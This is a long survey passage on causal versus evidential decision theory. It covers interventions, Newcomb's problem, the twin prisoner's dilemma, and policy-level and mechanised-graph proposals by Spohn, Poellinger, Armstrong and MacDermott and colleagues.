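Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, defends treating acts as interventions by pointing to the absurd results of conditioning on them instead. Patients would avoid the doctor to make it less probable that they are seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. He holds that three decades of research on causal inference have settled what should replace the conditional probability. That research settled how to calculate the effects of an intervention. But Pearl writes an agent's options as do(X = x) from the outset, which assumes that choosing is intervening, and a defender of EDT might deny that assumption.

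Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, centred the dispute on that assumption. They represent an intervention as a separate event. In the twin case, this means adding a variable I with an arrow to A. One value of I makes the agent cooperate, another makes her defect, and a third lets the code determine A. Nothing in the graph causes I, and I affects other variables only through A. By the causal Markov condition, I is then independent of the code and of what the twin does.

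An agent can follow the rule of EDT and still get the answer of CDT if she conditions on the intervention to cooperate rather than on the cooperation itself. The probability that her twin cooperates then stays at 0.5, so defecting is better. On this proposal, both camps use the same rule but disagree about what happens when someone decides. The causal theorist thinks an intervention occurs, while the evidential theorist thinks the act follows from its usual causes. In a passage that Stern quotes, Glymour and Meek write that the difference "does not turn on any difference in normative principles".

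The proposal would turn a stalemate about rationality into a question about causes, which evidence might help answer. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, revisits and extends the proposal, applying it to agents who consult crystal balls or meet time travellers. He also defends what he calls a causal decision metatheory, on which people should draw a decision problem's causal graph and state which question they are asking about it before they argue about the problem. Two people who disagree about Newcomb's problem may have drawn different graphs or asked different questions about the same graph.

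Pearl's do-operator and Glymour and Meek's variable I give the same numbers in the twin case, but the do-operator is only a way of supposing that a variable has some value. It works for any variable in the graph, even if nothing could set that variable from outside. It is close to the imaging that Joyce uses to state CDT, and Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* shows that in causal models without cycles the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities. Glymour and Meek's agent instead conditions on an event, so the event has to be possible.

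### When nothing can intervene

In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2017) doubts that a choice is always an intervention. He describes a player in Newcomb's problem whose choice is fully determined by causal factors in her makeup. The predictor sometimes errs because he sees only imperfect signs of those factors. In this version nothing outside the graph influences the choice, so no event could serve as the intervention I, yet the player still has a decision to make. Schwarz observes that hardly anyone thinks robots have a free will that escapes causation, yet robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory to program them.

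Without the stray voltages, the twin case is like this. The code determines both acts, and no event could make the agent cooperate independently of it. Pearl's operator still gives the twin a 0.5 probability of cooperating, because deleting an equation is only a step in a calculation. But the agent is supposing something she knows never happens, which is another form of the small miracle.

With the voltages restored, interventions exist, but the agent does not perform them. Schwarz imagines random electromagnetic fluctuations in a player's muscles that occasionally cause her to take one box. These fluctuations fit the technical definition of an intervention because they set the act independently of its other causes. They do not respond to her beliefs or desires, and she has no control over them. The surge that forces an agent to cooperate also fits the definition, and given such a surge,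 the twin's probability of cooperating is indeed 0.5. But an agent deciding whether to cooperate is not asking how she would fare if a surge moved her. This is easy to miss because "intervene" ordinarily suggests something an agent does deliberately.

A two-boxer can accept all this and still model the choice as an intervention. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* sets out a view on which a choice is genuine only if none of the other factors under consideration causes it, and the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the predictor's record should make a Newcomb player confident that her choice is not genuine, but she should ignore the cases where it is not and choose what is best if it is. This rescues two-boxing by basing the advice on a possibility that the player thinks very unlikely. She also gets the result of her choice in the cases she ignores, which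 are nearly all of them.

In the last chapter of his dissertation, Stern argues that agents should sometimes regard themselves as intervening, sometimes regard themselves as not intervening, and sometimes be unsure which they are doing. On his view, neither CDT nor EDT is right in every case, and a general theory has to cover the agent who is unsure.

The twin case shows what is at stake. Let h be the agent's probability that her choice is an intervention, the same whichever act she chooses, and suppose that otherwise the link with her twin has its usual strength. Conditional on cooperating, she should give the twin's cooperation a probability of 0.5h + 0.99(1 − h). Conditional on defecting, the figure is 0.5h + 0.01(1 − h). The values are:

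- Cooperate: 2.97 − 1.47h
- Defect: 1.04 + 1.96h

The agent should cooperate if h, her credence that she is intervening, is below about 0.56. This result resembles Kment's weighted average, with h in place of her credence that her choice is open. An agent who knows that she runs on copied source code has little reason to set h high.

### Acting on a spurious correlation

Even if interventions are available and are the agent's own, Glymour and Meek's rule can lead her to act on a correlation that has nothing to do with what she causes. Stern notes that Glymour and Meek mentioned a version of this difficulty. He developed it into an objection to their rule, and Schwarz gives a numerical version.

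A common cause lies behind an act A and an outcome O, and a variable I allows the agent to intervene on the act. She knows the graph but is unsure of the probabilities. On hypothesis H1, the events I = 1 and O = 1 each have a probability of 0.9. On hypothesis H2, each has a probability of 0.1. She gives both hypotheses a credence of 0.5. On both, I and O are independent, as the causal Markov condition requires. Writing Cr for her credence:

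1. Cr(O = 1) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. In the same way, Cr(I = 1) = 0.5.
2. By Bayes' theorem, Cr(H1 | I = 1) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9, so Cr(H2 | I = 1) = 0.1.
3. Within each hypothesis, I makes no difference to O. So Cr(O = 1 | I = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Her credence in the outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.82 if she assumes that she intervenes to perform the first act, and falls to 0.18 if she assumes that she performs the other. If she wants the outcome, Glymour and Meek's rule favours the first act, even though she is certain that her intervention neither affects the outcome nor shares a cause with it. Her intervention is evidence about which hypothesis is true, just as one toss of a coin with an unknown bias is evidence about the next.

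In a case of Stern's, one meteorologist gives a chance of 0.8 to rain in New Orleans and 0.8 to bad air in Shanghai, while another gives 0.4 to each. A listener knows that one of them is right but has no idea which. When she sees rain in New Orleans, she should become more confident in the first meteorologist, and her credence in bad air in Shanghai should rise from 0.6 to about 0.67. So the Markov condition limits what the chances can be without limiting a reasonable person's credences in the same way. A causal theorist can accept the listener's inference but rejects using an inference of this kind to choose an act.

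Stern's remedy is to calculate the value of each act separately within each causal model and only then take an average:

Value of A = the sum, over all models K, of Cr(K) × [the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(O | do(A), K) × V(O)]

A model here consists of a graph and its chances. In Schwarz's example, O = 1 has a chance of 0.9 under H1 and 0.1 under H2 whichever act the agent performs, so its average chance is 0.5 for both acts. The formula is Lewis's, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. Stern thinks this improves on Lewis, because no human can entertain a complete hypothesis about everything that depends on her acts. A causal model needs to include only the variables that matter to the decision and their common causes.

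In his 2017 post, Schwarz replied that Stern's formula removes non-causal evidence twice, once by averaging over models and once with the do-operator, and that averaging alone is enough. He proposed dividing Newcomb's problem into two models with the same graph, one in which the opaque box is certain to be empty and one in which it is certain to be full. Within either model, conditioning on the player's ordinary act gives no evidence about the box's contents. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 in both, and the calculation doesn't require identifying an intervention or who performs it. The result is the theory of Lewis and Skyrms with causal models added, but without interventions.

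Schwarz changed his mind after talking to Stern. In *IDT again*, he points out that the divided models violate another standard rule for causal graphs, the minimality condition. This condition rules out idle arrows, which are arrows that could be removed with the graph still satisfying the Markov condition. When the box is certain to be full, its contents do not vary with the prediction, so the arrow from the prediction to the box is idle. Dividing the twin case according to what the code is would make the arrows from the code idle in the same way. One could insist that the contents still vary with the prediction, but then the choice would again be evidence about the contents. The only solution Schwarz sees is to use unusual conditional probabilities that already have the causal direction built in.

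Under the orthodox rules, a player who knows the predictor's accuracy has only one causal model, so averaging over models changes nothing. Only the do-operator could then lead her to take both boxes. But she expects the predictor to have foreseen whatever she decides, so she can hardly regard her decision as an influence from outside the graph. Schwarz concludes that Stern's theory, too, can recommend acting on a spurious correlation, and says he is "even more reserved" about using causal models in decision theory. His argument counts against using causal models as dependency hypotheses, but not against Lewis's formula, which never had to satisfy the minimality condition.

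In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern returns to Glymour and Meek's original rule and tries to save it by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. He proves that if two events are independent under every hypothesis, and every hypothesis gives one of them the same probability, then they remain independent when the hypotheses are averaged. Had H1 and H2 both given I = 1 a chance of 0.5, the agent's intervention would have given her no evidence about which was true, and her credence in the outcome would have stayed at 0.5. Stern therefore considers two conditions on genuine choice. "Chance transparency" requires the agent to be certain of the chance that she will choose each option, and "chance indifference" requires every option to have the same chance.

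People come to decisions with inclinations from their genes and upbringing. Stern acknowledges this, and says that if chance indifference proves naive, he would regard that as the beginning of a new argument against CDT's verdicts. An agent who believes that her source code strongly inclines her one way has reason to doubt that she satisfies chance indifference.

### Evidence about the outcome

What Stern calls exotic choices also cause trouble. In these, the agent has evidence about the outcome before she chooses, perhaps from a time traveller or a crystal ball. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge about the future that future events cause. He notes that someone who thinks foreknowledge is impossible can still accept that it may be rational to take it seriously.

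Hitchcock's approach handles some of these cases well. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* describes a case in which smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle has told a would-be smoker that her lungs will blacken whatever she does, so she might as well smoke. On Hitchcock's approach, she should assume that she intervenes and then account for the oracle's news. Given that her lungs will be black, intervening to smoke is no further evidence of cancer, so the calculation favours smoking. Causal theorists who hold that only objective causation matters find it harder to explain why she might as well smoke, because smoking still causes cancer in her world.

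The approach fails when the agent's evidence concerns something with more than one cause. Suppose a woman eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers. Normally, whether the lunch was contaminated has no bearing on whether the dinner was. But if she falls ill and then learns that the lunch was safe, she should suspect the dinner. Knowing about a common effect makes its causes correlated. Such an effect is called a collider because the arrows from its causes meet there in the graph.

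Stern takes his plainest example from the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down the door if it is still standing. A crystal ball shows a resident that her door will be down tomorrow morning. She could kick it down herself, though she would hurt her foot. Suppose that nothing else could break it. If she intervenes to kick the door down, the fallen door is no longer evidence of burglary, and the probability that she is burgled is 1/1,000. If she intervenes to leave the door alone, only the burglar can have broken it, so she is certain to lose her belongings. Under Glymour and Meek's rule, she should kick. A causal theorist replies that kicking the door does not affect which house the burglar picks.

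A collider can also link the choices of two strangers who share no source code and no common cause. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, whatever the agent does. A lamp will light up if the two choices match, and a crystal ball shows the lamp lit. Given that evidence, intervening on the agent's choice makes it certain that the stranger chooses the same way, as a perfect twin would. Cooperating is therefore worth 3 and defecting 1.

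Stern restores the causal verdict by having the agent update on an intervention that brings the evidence about, rather than on the evidence itself. The resident should reason as if something outside the graph will bring the door down, whatever she and the burglar do. The probability of burglary is then 1/1,000 whether or not she kicks the door, so she should not kick it. In the lamp case, the agent should reason as if something else will switch the lamp on. The stranger's probability of cooperating returns to 0.5, and defecting has the higher expected payoff, 3 against 1.5.

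To justify this, Stern draws on the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that a present volition is "(for us) irrelevant to any past event". For Ramsey, an agent who is deliberating should ignore any evidence her choice would give about what she takes as settled. Usually she takes only past matters as settled, but with a crystal ball she can also take part of the future as settled. Stern concludes that a genuine choice has to be free in two ways. The other factors in the graph must not cause it, and it must be independent of everything the agent already has evidence about.

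Stern's proposal has a serious drawback, as he partly acknowledges. He thinks the resident should only pretend, while she deliberates, that her door will fall for reasons unrelated to her choice, and should not actually believe it. If she leaves the door alone, she will go to bed expecting a burglary, although she chose on the basis of a probability of 1/1,000. Stern remarks that having to give up the usual Bayesian rule of updating on the evidence one has may be the start of a new argument against CDT. He also says that when an agent is certain that the evidence is a result of the choice she is now making, she has no genuine choice and it doesn't matter what she does.

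Stern also mentions that those who are not committed to CDT could keep the requirement that a choice be independent of what the agent has evidence about, but drop the requirement that nothing in the graph cause the choice. An agent who has no evidence about her source code could then treat her choice as evidence about that code, and so about her twin. Stern links this idea to the philosopher Huw Price.

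### Causation from the deliberator's standpoint

*Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) proposes a different account of causation, in which B causally depends on A just in case an expert would treat A as making a difference to the probability of B when deciding whether to bring A about. On this account, causal dependence is evidential dependence from the deliberator's standpoint, so CDT only restates EDT and the two cannot conflict.

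Price argues by comparison with chance. A player bets on a fair coin, and a winning bet pays $100 on heads or $50 on tails. A reliable source with a crystal ball tells her that the coin lands tails about 99% of the times she bets. She should bet on heads given the known chances, but given the new evidence, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50. David Lewis accepted that evidence of this kind overrides known chances. Price asks why evidence should not override causal beliefs in the same way when a player faces Newcomb's predictor.

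By Price's definition, the contents of the opaque box causally depend on the player's choice, even though the predictor filled it earlier, and Price accepts that this is backward causation. He rejects the familiar claim that a one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer had she taken both boxes. He thinks she would have received only $1,000, and he regards this as an ordinary causal counterfactual, not a backtracking one.

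Price denies that the definition has the absurd implication that people can rid themselves of a gene by giving up cigarettes. He relies on the tickle defence, which says that an agent who knows her own desires should not treat her choice to smoke as further evidence about her genes. He also proposes a test in which chance decides which people follow EDT and which follow CDT. If those who follow EDT still do better, the dependence is real from the agent's standpoint; otherwise, the correlation was never evidence for someone making the choice. In the smoking case, assigning people at random to smoke or abstain would leave their genes unchanged, so the correlation would disappear. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor would presumably foresee what people did under their assigned rule, so the one-boxers would still be rich.

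Price's definition applies to a distant twin, though his examples do not include one. If the agent can learn the source code before choosing, that knowledge screens off her act from the twin's choice, which then does not causally depend on hers. If she can discover what the code will do only by deliberating, her choice remains evidence about the twin's while she makes it. On his definition, the twin's choice then causally depends on hers, even if no signal could ever pass between them.

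From the twin's standpoint, the dependence runs the other way. Causal graphs have no cycles, so no single graph can contain arrows in both directions. Price's causal relations would therefore have to be relative to a deliberator's standpoint in a way that ordinary causal relations are not.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the test of imagining a randomized experiment gives different answers depending on what the experimenter randomizes. If the experimenter randomly assigns a decision rule to the agent alone, the twin's choice is unaffected and the correlation disappears. If the experimenter assigns the rule to the source code before both copies run, twins who follow evidential decision theory get 3 each and twins who follow causal decision theory get 1 each. This second experiment intervenes on a policy rather than an act. People who think the agent's deliberation settles only her own act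 will regard the first experiment as the relevant one, while those who think it settles what the shared code does will prefer the second.

Many philosophers would object that such a dependence is not causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a common idea that if C causes E, then one can change E by manipulating C in the right way. Price himself defended a version of this idea with Peter Menzies in 1993. But a technician who forced the agent's machine to cooperate would change nothing in the twin's room. Price could answer that the technician's act is not the agent's choice, and that only the agent's own standpoint matters to her decision. This reply implies that her choice is not an intervention.

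Price says that his opponents may keep the ordinary notion of "causal" if they admit that rational choice does not always follow causation in that sense. Calling the distant twin's choice causally dependent on the agent's therefore gives her a reason to cooperate only if Price is right that evidence should guide her. His main argument is that two-boxers cannot explain, without assuming their own conclusion, why causation should guide choice when the evidence favors a different choice.

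The coin bet supports Price less than it first appears, because neither bet dominates the other. Betting on heads pays more only if the coin lands heads, which is very improbable on the player's own evidence. In the twin case, the agent does better by defecting whatever the twin does, so a causal theorist can follow the evidence about the coin and still defect. Price anticipates this reply and denies that the twin's choice, or the contents of the box, would have been the same had the agent acted differently. A causal theorist who reads that counterfactual as Lewis does will not accept the denial.

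## Redrawing the graph with dispositions, policies and non-causal links

An intervention on an act cuts the arrows into it, which removes the act's link to a predictor or a twin. Several authors accept that rule but change the graph or the variable the agent sets. Some add a variable for the agent's state of mind or whole policy, and others add non-causal links. All of these changes can favour one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but they do not all favour cooperating with a twin.

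### A decision that causes the prediction

Wolfgang Spohn was a convinced two-boxer from 1976 until he changed his mind some decades later. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He approaches the question through the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of misery and no lasting harm. The reward depends only on whether a brain scanner detects the intention. By noon the reward is already settled, and drinking brings only misery. Someone who expects to decide at noon therefore expects not to drink, and so cannot form the intention.

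Spohn points out that the scientist asked for a decision before midnight. If the agent really decides by then, her decision causes both the scanner's reading that night and her drinking the next day. The $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness, so she should decide to drink. Spohn holds that having decided includes refusing to reopen the question, so the agent drinks at noon without further thought.

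To represent this, he adds a variable for the "decision situation", which consists of the agent's beliefs and desires and the intention they lead to. The graph for Newcomb's problem then has four arrows:

- from the decision situation to the act
- from the decision situation to the prediction
- from the act to the payoff
- from the prediction to the payoff

These are all ordinary causal arrows, and none runs backwards in time. Because the decision is now a cause of the prediction, deciding to one-box has the value that EDT gives to one-boxing, and likewise for two-boxing.

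In 1982 the philosopher Ellery Eells drew a similar graph but reached the opposite conclusion. In his version, some earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision situation, and the decision situation causes the act. As in the tickle defence, an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires gets no further evidence about the prediction from her act, so she should take both boxes.

The two graphs differ in what the predictor examined. Spohn's graph fits a predictor who detects the player's intention, while Eells's fits one who studies her genes or upbringing. In the usual story, we know only that the predictor is reliable, which is compatible with either graph.

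Spohn uses the same distinction to answer the smoking lesion problem. When a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, he thinks a person who has the desire should smoke. He then imagines a variant in which the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking. In that case, he says, a rational person would neither smoke nor want to. Spohn therefore has a rule for which backtracking to allow, which Terence Horgan's proposal lacked. A correlation between an act and something it doesn't cause counts only if the agent's own decision situation is their common cause.

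It is less clear that the result is still causal decision theory. Applying Pearl's do-operator to the act in Spohn's graph erases the arrow from the decision situation to the act. The prediction then stays as it was, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. Spohn avoids this by treating the ordinary graph, which leaves out the agent's state of mind, as a summary of the fuller one. He derives it in two steps:

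1. Remove the decision situation. The act and the prediction are still correlated, so an arrow has to join them. Spohn draws it from the act to the prediction, although the prediction came first.
2. Delete all arrows into the act, as CDT requires. The arrow to the prediction remains, because it leads out of the act.

Spohn calls the arrow from the act to the prediction a "shadow arrow". It represents a hidden common cause, not backward causation. The order of the steps matters, because if one deletes the arrow into the act before removing the decision situation, nothing connects the act to the prediction and two-boxing is optimal.

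The direction of the arrow matters just as much. Under Spohn's general rule for simplifying causal graphs, such arrows run from the earlier event to the later one. Here the arrow would run from the prediction to the act, and the second step would delete it. Spohn makes an exception and draws it from the act to the prediction, because he thinks timing should be irrelevant. If the decision had influenced an event after the act, the arrow from the act to that event would have remained, and he sees no reason to treat an earlier side effect differently. A causal theorist could agree about timing and conclude that both arrows should be deleted, since changing the act alone would alter neither event.

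Spohn insists that he has not become an evidential theorist, because every arrow in the fuller graph is causal and he still advises smoking in the ordinary lesion case. His description of the graph is fair, but he evaluates a decision by its effects, whereas CDT in its usual form evaluates an act.

His account also requires the decision to come before the prediction, but a Newcomb player may not hear of the game until the boxes are full. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberation only reveals this to her. He compares such a commitment to a belief someone holds without having thought about it, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

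Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects on the common-sense ground that people can reconsider an earlier view and end up with a quite different one. Neal builds this into the problem by giving players ample time to think after the boxes are full and leaving them free, in the ordinary sense, to change their minds.

Spohn's own definitions make the objection hard to answer. He holds that, from the agent's standpoint, an act can result from only one decision, so if she expects to decide again, she has not yet decided. A player who reconsiders in front of the boxes therefore decides too late to influence the prediction. The predictor may still foresee her decision, but only from earlier facts that also shape her reconsideration. This is the causal structure in Eells's graph, which supports two-boxing.

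The twin prisoner's dilemma already has Eells's structure. The agent's decision situation causes her act, the twin's decision situation causes the twin's act, and their shared source code causes both decision situations. Nothing the agent decides affects the twin's act, so this reasoning leads her to defect. Spohn defends cooperation with a separate idea, the dependency equilibrium, which is a joint belief about all the players' acts under which each act played is best by conditional expected utility.

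### Links that are not causal

The philosopher Roland Poellinger wants to justify one-boxing without a hidden common cause. In *Concrete Causation* (2012), he objects that on Spohn's account, deciding amounts to discovering an inclination one already had. He also doubts that the shadow arrow can guide a choice. If the arrow stands for a common cause, and that cause is again the decision situation, the explanation has to start over. If the agent merely observes which values are correlated, she is reasoning like an evidential decision theorist.

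Poellinger instead adds a second kind of link to the graph, called an "epistemic contour". It has no direction and represents a one-to-one relation between two variables, so the value of either fixes the value of the other. One of his examples joins "lightning", from an everyday account of thunderstorms, to "atmospheric electrostatic discharge", from a scientific one. Causal graphs normally exclude such pairs because the variables in a graph must stand for distinct things. Poellinger includes them and adds the rule that an intervention cuts arrows but never a contour. Setting the variable at one end of a contour also sets the variable at the other end, and it cuts the causal arrows into both.

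In his graph of Newcomb's problem, a contour joins the player's act to the forecast. An arrow leads from the forecast to the filling of the opaque box, and the payoff depends on the filling and the act. Intervening to take one box works as follows:

1. The intervention cuts the arrow from the player's deliberation to her act.
2. The contour stays in place, so the forecast becomes "one box".
3. The forecast causes the predictor to put in the million, and the player gets $1,000,000.

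Intervening to take both boxes leads to $1,000 by the same steps. A contour allows no exceptions, so the forecast is always right. To represent a 99% accurate predictor, one could allow errors between the forecast and the filling of the box. Poellinger's *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* (2013) presents the approach as a reply to Spohn that stays closer to Nozick's story. His dissertation extends it to the prisoner's dilemma, where the contour represents each prisoner's assumption that the other thinks the same way, and both should stay silent.

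An intervention along the contour between lightning and electrical discharge is easy to interpret. They are one event under two descriptions, so anyone who produces the discharge has produced the lightning. The twins' choices, however, are separate events in separate rooms. Poellinger says that variables joined by a contour cannot owe their correlation to a common cause, since intervening on either one changes the other. The twins' choices meet neither condition, because they have a common cause in the twins' source code, and forcing one twin to cooperate would not affect the other.

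Poellinger could reply that he is not describing physical events, because he regards a causal graph as a way of organising what an agent knows. He grants that information passing back in time along his contour would not hold up as physics. But then "intervening" on the act means supposing that one performs it and inferring what else must be true, and along the contour this is the same inference an evidential theorist makes.

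The proposal still differs from EDT because an intervention still cuts ordinary arrows. A smoker who intervenes cuts the arrow from the lesion to smoking, and so may smoke. Poellinger thinks medical cases involve real common causes, whose influence a free choice would cancel. But the twins also have a real common cause, so the verdict depends on the modeller's decision to draw a contour for the twins and arrows for the smoker.

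Poellinger also forbids setting the two ends of a contour to conflicting values, because the equations would then have no solution. In the twin case, this rules out the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Without those outcomes, one cannot state the dominance argument for defecting. A causal theorist will reply that two technicians, one in each room, could produce either mixed outcome at will.

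Poellinger acknowledges that contours conflict with the Markov condition. He quotes Pearl, who doubted that models violating the condition would be much use for decisions, because it is unclear how to predict the effects of an intervention without listing them all in advance. Poellinger's rules do yield predictions, but they do so by stipulating that the link survives an intervention, which is what the two camps disagree about.

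An agent could instead learn from experience which links to draw. In *ACDT*, a post from 2020, the researcher Stuart Armstrong describes an "(a)causal" agent that follows CDT with one change:

1. It deletes the arrows into its decision, as CDT requires.
2. It considers graphs with extra arrows leading from its decision to any other variable.
3. It works out which of these graphs best predicts what it has observed.
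4. It chooses the act with the best consequences in that graph.

The extra arrows cannot create a cycle, because no arrows now lead into the decision. After trying both options over a few rounds of Newcomb's problem, the agent finds that a graph with an arrow from its decision to the prediction fits best, so it takes one box. When it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, it learns that the two choices always match, so it cooperates. Armstrong takes no position on what the extra arrows are. They might represent backward causation or merely the presence of a predictor.

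This agent and an evidential one act differently in a problem called XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and foresees how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this. Under EDT she pays, because a recipient who pays is certain to have no termites. But paying doesn't affect whether there are termites, only whether she is the kind of person who receives such letters.

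Armstrong expects that, after enough similar cases, his agent would learn to keep the arrow from its decision to the letter, drop the one from its decision to the termites, and refuse to pay. The agent would have to include cases where no letter came, because among recipients, those who pay are exactly those whose houses have no termites.

What the agent learns depends on how it made its earlier choices. It used its own algorithm, which the predictor could study. If it had tossed a coin whose outcome the predictor could not foresee, the correlation would have disappeared, and the agent would have had no reason to draw the arrow. So the arrow represents a correlation that holds when the agent chooses in its usual way, and an intervention from outside would not produce the same result.

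The agent also has to play repeatedly and see the results, so it gets no data from a twin whose choice it never discovers. Armstrong notes that his agent may never trade with agents it cannot observe, and he leaves open whether that is a fault. The agent could generalise from other agents, but it would first have to learn that what happens to them is evidence about its own graph. In the lesion world, learning this could mislead it, because smoking and cancer are strongly correlated in other people's records.

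A further case, counterfactual mugging, leads Armstrong to consider a larger change. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. An agent who has already seen tails gains nothing by paying, and an arrow from her decision to the heads outcome would not help, because on heads she has no decision to make. Armstrong suggests that it would be more natural to attach the extra arrows to the agent's policy, the rule that determines what she does for each observation she might make. With the arrows attached there, the agent pays when the coin lands tails.

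### A variable for the policy

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) include policies in causal graphs in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. In a mechanised graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its other parents. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which is her policy if she has only one decision to make.

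In Newcomb's problem, one arrow leads from the player's policy to her act. Another leads from her policy to the mechanism that produces the prediction, because the predictor bases its forecast on how she is disposed to choose. Intervening on her act cuts the arrow from her policy and does not change the prediction, whereas intervening on her policy changes both the act and the prediction. A policy of one-boxing is therefore better than a policy of two-boxing, and the calculation uses only ordinary causal arrows.

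MacDermott and colleagues use the graphs to classify decision theories by two questions. One is whether the agent conditions on something, intervenes on it in a physical causal graph, or intervenes on it in what they call a logical-causal graph. Intervening on a policy in a physical graph changes the agent's own policy and whatever that physically affects, while intervening on it in a logical-causal graph changes what the agent's source code compiles to wherever anyone runs it.

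The other question is whether the agent is "updateful" and evaluates acts in light of what she has observed, or "updateless" and evaluates whole policies from the standpoint she had before observing anything.

Write A for the act, R for the policy, O for what the agent observes and E[U | …] for expected utility. The six theories then assign these values:

- **EDT:** E[U | A = a, O = o]
- **CDT:** E[U | do(A = a), O = o], in a physical causal graph
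- **Updateful FDT:** E[U | do(A = a), O = o], in a logical-causal graph
- **Updateless EDT:** E[U | R = r]
- **Updateless CDT:** E[U | do(R = r)], in a physical causal graph
- **FDT:** E[U | do(R = r)], in a logical-causal graph

Updateless CDT is also called "policy-CDT". MacDermott and colleagues had not seen updateful FDT in earlier work, though they note some similarity to Spohn's proposal. They suggest that one could obtain its graph by reversing the arrow between policy and act, so that choosing an act logically affects the policy.

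To separate updateful from updateless theories, they use a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the player will take just that box on seeing it full. The verdicts on three problems are:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
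| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent version, a player who can see the million learns nothing more about the prediction from her own choice. Under both EDT and CDT, she compares a certain $1,001,000 with a certain $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. But the predictor foresees this 99% of the time, so players who reason this way usually find the box empty and get an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. A player whose policy is to take one box if it is full, and both if it is not, gets an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

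To obtain the larger sum, the player has to evaluate policies and also set aside what she has seen. If she first takes into account that the box is full, her policy can no longer affect its contents, and the best policy is again to take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues describe setting the observation aside as acting on the commitment one would have made beforehand, given the chance. Agents who follow EDT or CDT would make that commitment if offered the chance before the prediction.

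A mechanised graph also removes a contradiction from the transparent version. Suppose the predictor forecasts what the player will do, and she decides to take one box only if the million is missing. Any forecast will then be wrong, so the predictor cannot be reliable. In the graph, the act and the prediction would influence each other, which makes a cycle. MacDermott and colleagues propose that accurate predictions should always depend on the policy and never on the act. The predictor then forecasts how the player would respond to a full box, and it can be right about that even if she never sees one.

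### Is choosing a policy still causal decision theory?

Updateless CDT requires no shadow arrows or contours. It also lets a player take one box and smoke, a combination that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted and that the graphs in the previous section could not support. Setting a person's policy changes the prediction, which is downstream of the policy, but not the lesion, which is upstream.

The evidence for the calculation could come from a randomised trial, much like the one Price imagined. According to MacDermott and colleagues, a researcher could estimate the values for CDT by assigning acts at random, so that the predictor could not have foreseen them, and the values for updateless CDT by assigning decision rules instead. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) similarly includes a variable for the decision theory an agent follows, so that one can ask what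 would happen if a whole population had to follow a given theory.

A causal theorist can accept all of these figures and still take both boxes. The policy that influenced the predictor is the one the player had when the predictor examined her. By the time she chooses, that policy is in the past, as the prediction is. If she could have chosen the policy beforehand, CDT would have favoured one-boxing. She now faces a different decision, and she can treat it as a choice of that policy only by assuming that she can still set it. Neal raised the same difficulty for Spohn's proposal when he asked what happens if the player reconsiders.

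Some advocates of choosing policies or dispositions accept that their view departs from CDT. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* revises a theory by the philosopher David Gauthier and presents it as a rival to CDT. The paper holds that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either theory, and defends the dispositional one as better suited to the purposes for which people actually use a notion of rationality.

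### Why a twin differs from a predictor

Being willing to intervene on her policy does not by itself give an agent a reason to cooperate with her twin. In the physical graph, the shared source code causes both twins' policies, and no arrow leads from one policy to the other. If the agent intervenes on her own policy, she cuts the arrow from the code to that policy, and her twin's policy stays the same. Being updateless does not help either, because neither twin observes anything before choosing.

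The earlier example of two machines with occasional stray voltages shows the size of the effect. The agent might set her act, her own machine's policy or the code itself:

| What she sets | Twin cooperates, if she sets it to cooperate | Twin cooperates, if she sets it to defect | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her act | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Her own policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.51 | 2.99 |
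| The shared code | 0.995 | 0.005 | 2.99 | 1.01 |

If she sets her policy instead of her act, the values change only slightly, because a voltage may still override the policy. Cooperation becomes better only when she sets something that both machines share.

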